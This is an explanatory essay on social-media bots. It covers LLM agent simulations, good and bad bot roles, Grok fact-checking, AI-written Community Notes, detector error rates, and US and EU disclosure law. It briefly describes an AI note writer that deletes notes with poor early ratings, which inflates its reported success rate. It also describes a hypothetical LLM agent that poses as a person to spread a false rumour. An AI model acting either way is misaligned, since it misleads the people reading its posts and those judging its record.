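Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, analysed 13,835 simulated users who saw real posts from Twitter. Without any intervention, a user liked, shared or otherwise engaged with news 0.027 times per step. Adding two news posts at random positions in each 40-post feed raised this to 0.227, and adding four raised it to 0.363. Placing two posts at the top of the feed raised it to 1.618, about seven times the rate when two were placed at random.

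The researchers compared the simulated effect of adding news with an experiment on people and found that both showed gains of similar size relative to the amount of news added. That is better evidence than most simulations have. But the human study measured news watching rather than likes and shares, and the comparison didn't cover moving posts to the top, which produced the most striking result. The simulated users processed all 40 posts at once, so that result may partly reflect how a language model reads a long prompt. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, and their results support that use.

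### Why validation is difficult

A simulated user can sound convincing and still behave unlike a real one. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations. In 22 of them, the main check was subjective, such as whether people found the agents believable or whether the results resembled a familiar social pattern. They argue for testing *operational validity*, or whether a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

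Simulated users tend to vary less than real ones, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). They also often move towards agreement where real users would keep arguing, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

Differences between people matter a great deal in a study of tipping points. Suppose each of a town's 100 residents will repeat a rumour once enough others have. If the first needs nobody else, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on, everyone ends up repeating it. If all 100 need fifty others, nobody starts, even though the average number needed is almost the same (50 instead of 49.5).

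Simulated users may also be easier to influence than real people. The makers of OASIS, the software used in Li and colleagues' study, found that an initial like or dislike affected their agents more than it affected people. A simulation with this bias would exaggerate the influence of amplifiers.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Putting the same persona in a different format changed one model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another's by only one point. A researcher who tried a single format could easily mistake its effect for a finding about society.

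### What a simulation would have to predict

To guide policy, a simulation has to forecast something people can measure. If a health agency wanted to add 320 openly labelled good bots to a conversation with 200 conspiracy bots, BotSim would have to predict how many fewer people would believe the conspiracy theory four weeks later, with a margin of error. It can't do this yet, partly because Ng and Carley don't specify how long a simulation step lasts.

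Researchers should set the model's rules and publish its forecast before seeing the outcome. They could start with past events, for example by fitting the model to the first week of a rumour and predicting how many people would post it each day after fact-checkers intervened. The model should predict this more accurately than a forecast that just continues the existing trend.

A simulation should also reproduce experiments in which bots failed to persuade people, such as Bail and colleagues' test of exposure to opposing political views. If BotSim's rule applied to the 24 messages a day that those bots reposted, people who read 80% of them would have changed sides in about four days. Party loyalty is probably harder to change than belief in a new rumour. If so, the model needs different thresholds for different beliefs, and evidence for each threshold.

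The preferred policy should remain the best one when researchers vary uncertain assumptions, such as a threshold of 5 to 139 exposures. If the simulation uses language models, the policy should also remain the best one when researchers change the model or persona format. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about policy need the strictest checks of this kind, because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions. A model that passed these checks would justify a limited trial with real users, who could still respond in ways its rules don't allow.

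## Deciding which bots to allow, label or remove

A platform has to decide what to do about bots long before any simulation can predict the result. Ng and Carley argue that it should base its rules on how people use a bot, not on whether software runs the account. A ban on automated reposting would stop both harmful and useful amplifiers. In their example, a society might ban an amplifier that spreads inaccurate information but welcome another that reposts where to find clean water and food after a hurricane.

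### Good and bad versions of each role

The argument is useful only if somebody can tell the two amplifiers apart. Ng and Carley propose yardsticks for this. Good bots post good content, promote positive emotions and use constructive BEND manoeuvres, such as building a community. Bad bots post bad content, promote anger or fear, link to disinformation sites and use destructive manoeuvres, such as dismissing or distorting. Ng and Carley also collected good and bad uses of each role from earlier studies:

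| Role | A good use | A bad use |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Moving people towards vaccination | Moving people away from it |
| Amplifier | Spreading government news in a crisis | Inflating a candidate's popularity |
| Cyborg | Saving work for politicians and influencers | Starting activism |
| Bridging | Gathering information from several parties | Carrying political manipulation between groups |
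| Repeater | Advertising a product constantly | Repeating divisive messages |
| Self-declared | Useful and creative bots | None listed |
| Synchronized | Sending news to regional accounts | Joining an influence campaign |
| Chaos | Organising reports of an earthquake | Polarising opinion |
| Announcer | Telling people where to get help | Broadcasting propaganda |
| Content generation | Warning of natural disasters | Producing harmful racial content |
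| Information correction | Preventing vandalism on Wikipedia | Replacing true information with false |
| Genre-specific | Campaigning for a candidate | Recruiting for extremist groups |
| Conversational | Giving emotional support | Using racist language |
| Engagement generation | Providing humour | Making disinformation spreaders look popular |
| News | Producing and distributing news | Spreading fake news |

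Some of these judgements are political, and people with different politics would make them differently. In their table, Ng and Carley count constant advertising as good and starting activism as bad. They also list publicising protests among the bad uses of announcers, but raising citizens' concerns about the government among the good uses of synchronized bots.

The criteria for telling good bots from bad ones give little help to a moderator who doesn't already know which content is good. Seven of the roles share a single entry, in which the good version posts "good content" and the bad version posts "bad content" and cites disinformation sources. For amplifiers, a high number of retweets is listed for both the good and the bad version.

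The emotion in a bot's posts is a poor guide to whether they are true. QuakeAlert, the bot in the invented earthquake town, frightens people because earthquakes are frightening. Tom, the language-model agent that falsely claims the dam has cracked, could begin his post by saying how proud he is of his wonderful neighbours. Claim Check has to dismiss Tom's claim to correct it, and *dismiss* is on the destructive list.

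A link to a disinformation site is better evidence because a moderator can check it. But lists of such sites usually rate whole publishers, so a link to a listed site counts against a bot even if the article is accurate or the bot is a fact-checker rebutting the story. A newly invented think tank won't be on any list at first, and Tom doesn't link to anything.

People will also dispute the lists. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of fact-checking requests on X, found that two AI systems rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from other accounts. Earlier work found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds. Even if all those ratings are correct, a rule based on them will affect Republicans more than Democrats, and Republicans will want to know who wrote the list.

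Ng and Carley suggest that some bots behave well between campaigns to keep their accounts alive, so a single assessment soon goes out of date.

### Whether hiding automation is itself wrong

On the opposing view, a bot that passes for a person wrongs the people it talks to, whether or not its claims are true. Even if the dam really had cracked, Tom's neighbours would wrongly believe that a harbour pilot had seen the damage, and anyone who argued with him would be wasting time trying to persuade a program. If ten such accounts repeated the claim, readers would count one source as ten.

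The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) justify disclosure on the grounds that people need to know they are dealing with AI to decide how far to trust it. Requiring disclosure is also practical because a platform can enforce it without judging whether a bot's claims about vaccines or elections are true.

This view covers some accounts it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. A newspaper that schedules its headlines deceives nobody, even if it never mentions the scheduling software. An activist in a dictatorship may have good reasons for not explaining how an account works. A paid troll who types every word by hand does the same harm as Tom but has no automation to disclose.

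Labels can also change how people receive accurate information. *@Grok Is This True?* includes an experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by AI systems. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, the assistant built into X, but this didn't happen with Perplexity, a rival system. If a label reveals which company made a bot, people may therefore react to the company.

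Requiring bots to disclose that they are automated is easiest to justify when they converse with people or pose as a person with a made-up life. Disclosure matters much less for a bot that posts weather forecasts, since readers don't rely on a person having typed them. For accounts that only repost, a rule against deceptive coordination does more good than a rule about automation, because it also covers people who do the same thing by hand.

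### Moderating and warning

AutoModerator is the busiest of Reddit's helpful bots. Sun and colleagues suggest that using one system for the whole site may make moderation more consistent and efficient. Their data measure how much AutoModerator does, but not how often it acts against the wrong post. To find that out, researchers would have to sample its removals and ask moderators which they would reverse.

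The best evidence on warning bots comes from the spring of 2023, when Twitter restricted automated posting through its API. Offices of the US National Weather Service warned that they could no longer post every alert automatically, and New York's transit agency stopped posting service updates on the platform. Within weeks, Twitter restored free access for public agencies that post emergency, weather and transport alerts. The episode shows that agencies depended on these bots, but it doesn't show how many people acted on the warnings.

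### Asking Grok

Users of X can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

The study also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites another version of the study, which used 188 posts and found agreement rates of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Grok looks worse than a professional in the smaller sample but about as good in the larger one. In both, the professionals disagreed with one another so often that matching them is a weak test of accuracy.

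Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. Fact-checking is probably even harder during fast-moving events. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok struggled in June 2025, when fabricated and recycled footage of the war was spreading online.

Wack and Warren studied what users ask about, using a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026. After they removed replies and deleted posts, 29,294 posts remained. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Perplexity checked a sample and agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If the verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that users doubted enough to check were accurate.

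A bot that confirms a real flood warning may be just as useful as one that refutes falsehoods, which is what people usually think of as a correcting bot.

Grok's answers are often hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 posts involving Grok and found that its replies often reached only small audiences.

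AI fact-checks seem to work for people who read them. In the survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, they made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. However, the participants had to look at the fact-checks, which users of X can ignore.

### AI-written Community Notes

In Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, volunteers propose notes and rate one another's. An algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them. X adopted this approach in September 2025 and marks the notes as AI-generated on the rating form.

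AI writers took over much of the note writing within a year. An early count in Columbia Journalism Review found eight AI accounts writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, a single AI writer was producing 52% of them, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues belong to the team that runs Community Notes, and they built that AI writer themselves, using Grok.

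Two outside studies compared AI notes with human ones and appear to disagree:

| Study | What it compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer's notes and human notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compares human and AI notes on different posts. People can write a note on any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, which are more likely to need one. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared notes on the same posts, but 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Human notes therefore collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for AI notes), and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

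Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 versus 0.18. Raters across the political spectrum liked them, although the advantage was smallest on the right. The AI label evidently didn't stop people from finding the notes helpful, which is encouraging for disclosure.

All these figures measure helpfulness rather than accuracy. An accurate note can fail because only one side likes it, and raters can miss a mistake in a note. R Street also reports that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. This success rate can easily be inflated, because the AI writer that Miller and colleagues describe deletes its notes when early ratings look bad, so many of its failures never receive a verdict.

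The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, objects instead that a project meant to give users power over fact-checking now depends on a tiny group of people who run bots. Miller and colleagues reply that human raters still decide which notes appear. This is an important safeguard, but raters can only choose among the notes that people or bots have written. Human writers still cover posts that bots miss, since 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

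Community Notes is also limited by X's rule that a note can appear only if it describes a post as misleading, however well the note is written. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were accurate, and this rule kept all of them from appearing. Only 3.3% of posts in the sample had a visible note of any kind.

### Five measures compared

| Measure | Roles it catches | Whom it harms by mistake | Evidence |
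|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure labels | Conversational bots and invented personas, if operators comply | People wrongly labelled as bots; useful bots whose readers distrust AI | Raters liked labelled AI notes; naming Grok divided the parties |
| Limits on posting or data access | Repeaters, amplifiers and announcers | Public agencies, hobbyists and researchers | Twitter's limits interrupted warnings; Reddit bots' submissions fell almost to zero after its charges began |
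| Removal of networks | Synchronized accounts and amplifiers, whoever runs them | Fans, activists and local newsrooms | Platforms publish removals but seldom their mistakes |
| Proof that a user is a person | Fully automated accounts that pose as people | People without the right documents or phone, and those who need anonymity | Little public evidence of its effect on influence |
| Ending payment for engagement | Accounts that provoke, repeat or amplify for money | Creators who earn an honest living | Little public evidence; state-backed operators don't need the money |

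Posting limits don't have to treat all bots alike. Community Notes gives each AI writer a daily quota based on its record:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes counted

A writer with 15 notes shown, 5 rejected and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% (shown minus rejected, divided by the total) and may submit 50 notes a day. With 22 shown, 2 rejected and 76 undecided, the rate is 20% and the quota rises to 500. New writers must first pass checks on their 50 latest notes, such as whether the links work. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later published notes for rating. A platform could license other bots in a similar way, but it would need raters whom a bot's operator couldn't imitate.

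Proof of personhood can establish that a person was present during a check, but not that the same person will write the account's later posts. X, for example, is testing a liveness check, which requires the user to show a live face to the camera. An operator can pay somebody to pass the check and then let a language model run the account. Trolls and cyborgs can pass without cheating. The check still hinders operators, especially those who rely on large numbers of accounts, because each account needs a different face.

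Platforms can instead reduce the financial motive for running such accounts by ending payments for engagement. X pays some subscribers according to the engagement their posts attract, so an account can earn money by starting quarrels whether or not a person runs it. Schroeder and colleagues' article on AI swarms also recommends cutting off such income. This measure doesn't require platforms to detect bots, but it would do little to stop Tom if his operator wants to spread distrust rather than make money.

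### The platforms' own rules

X permits automated accounts and offers them a label that names the account responsible. Its automation rules prohibit automated likes and automated replies sent to people merely because they used a certain keyword. The polite greeting bot that Grimme and colleagues built in thirty lines of code would break the rule on replies.

Meta's rules focus on identity. They prohibit fake accounts and what Meta calls "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in which accounts work together to mislead people about who is behind them. The rules apply whether people or software run the accounts.

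Reddit leaves many decisions to the moderators of each subreddit. The rules of r/changemyview prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments, so the University of Zurich's experiment broke them regardless of how persuasive or accurate the comments were. Bot makers also follow community guidelines called "Bottiquette", which Sun and colleagues credit with encouraging helpful bots.

Bluesky's guidance for developers says a bot may like, repost or reply to other users only if they have tagged it.

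Bluesky's rule would also restrict bots that correct people. Claim Check replies to the dam rumour without an invitation, so a fully automated version would break the rule, as would a bot that sent Munger's rebukes to people who used slurs. Grok would not, because it replies only when someone asks. The rule protects people from unwanted bots, but it may also leave a false post uncorrected unless a reader already doubts it.

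### Removing every flagged account

Suppose a platform with 100,000 users removes every account that its detector flags as a bot. There are 5,000 bots, 1,000 of which disclose that they are bots. The detector has the recall (51.4%) and false positive rate (17.8%) calculated earlier for BotBuster. Like BotBuster, it automatically flags any account with "bot" in its name, which includes all 1,000 of the disclosed bots.

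| | Removed | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16,910 | 78,090 |
| Bots that disclose what they are | 1,000 | 0 |
| Other bots | 1,570 | 2,430 |

The platform removes nearly eleven human accounts for every undisclosed bot. It also removes all the bots that disclosed that they were automated, so their owners learn to choose a different name next time. Bots fall from 5% of accounts to 3%.

If bots were more common, they would make up a larger share of the accounts removed, but the policy would still be a bad one. With 20,000 bots among the 100,000 accounts, the platform would remove 10,280 bots and 14,240 people.

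The platform could leave up the openly automated accounts, ask the other 18,480 flagged accounts to pass a liveness check, and remove those that fail. If 95% of people pass and 80% of bots fail, it would remove 1,256 bots and about 846 people. That is a great improvement, but the platform would still remove about two people for every three bots. Older users and people with poor cameras may be overrepresented among the 846.

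In the original example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 17.8% to about 0.14%, with no loss of recall, for 95% of the removed accounts to be bots. A platform's own detector may do much better than BotBuster, but automatic removal would be reasonable only if that detector were about 125 times less likely than BotBuster to flag a human account. Until then, a bot score is better used to choose which accounts a person should review.

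### American disclosure laws

The best-known bot law, passed by California in 2018, took effect in July 2019. It applies to accounts whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, automated. An operator breaks the law by using such an account to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of a message and so sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable.

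The intent requirement protects harmless bots, but it makes the law hard to enforce. A prosecutor has to identify the operator and prove their intent, and Overdorf and Schwartz found no reliable sign of intention even in platform data. The law probably doesn't cover Tom's rumour about the dam unless he is trying to sell repairs or influence an election. It often doesn't cover cyborgs either, because people do a substantial part of the posting. The law places no duty on platforms, and there is little public record of its enforcement.

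Several later state laws don't require proof of intent to deceive, but they cover a narrower range of conversations. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Utah's law, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires disclosure when a consumer clearly asks. California's separate law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable user could mistake the software for a person. All three laws mainly cover bots that serve customers or keep people company, and do little about amplifiers, repeaters or political personas.

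### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Europe's rules are broader. Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act but left that date unchanged. Its only extension under Article 50 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form.

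Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers of AI systems that interact directly with the public must design them so that users know they are AI. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly include AI bots on social networks. An AI agent should also disclose on whose behalf it acts, which would be more informative than an "automated" label alone. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

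Under a second duty, anyone who uses AI to publish text that informs people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance (a quick spelling check doesn't count) and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media profile.

Applied to the earthquake town, the laws reach very different accounts:

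| Account | California's 2018 bot law | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| QuakeAlert | Not covered, because it deceives nobody | Not covered if it follows fixed rules |
| Coast News | Not covered, because it deceives nobody | Not covered if it follows fixed rules |
| Dani | Covered only if the deception serves a sale or a vote | Not covered, because a simple script does the reposting |
| Tom | Covered only if the deception serves a sale or a vote | Covered, and must disclose that he is AI |
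| Claim Check | Not covered, because staff approve its posts | Not covered if staff properly review and send each reply |

Dani poses as a surfer and spreads the rumour eleven times, but Article 50 doesn't cover the account because its software is too simple. The article requires a label on a storm warning if a language model wrote it and nobody checked it, but not if a script produced it. These distinctions make sense for a law about AI, but treating Article 50 as a general law on bots would be a mistake.

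The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a test of whether people can tell an AI system from a human, which disclosure would invalidate. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore be exempt from Article 50 if it took place in the EU, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

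Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The duties have applied for only four months, which is too short to judge enforcement. They can cover operators outside the EU who expect their material to be used there, but a fine would be hard to collect from an anonymous bot farm.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 50 does not require platforms to label AI-generated posts that they only host for other people. The Commission encourages these platforms to preserve labels and help users recognise AI content, but their legal obligations come mainly from the Digital Services Act.

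The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to elections, public health and other public interests. The assessment must consider fake or automated use of the service. It can cover every role, including Dani's reposts and a troll's handwritten comments, because the duty depends on the risk and not on the software. The Act doesn't require platforms to remove all bots.

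In December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, partly over coordinated and automated manipulation around Romania's presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly for selling its blue "verified" badge without meaningfully checking who was behind an account, which could mislead users about whom to trust. The fine was also for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

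The Act also protects people whom a platform mistakes for bots. A platform that suspends an account must normally explain why, and larger platforms must let the user appeal to a process that doesn't rely on software alone. In the example of 100,000 users, 16,910 people could demand a human review. If they all did and each review took ten minutes, the platform would need about 2,800 hours of staff time.
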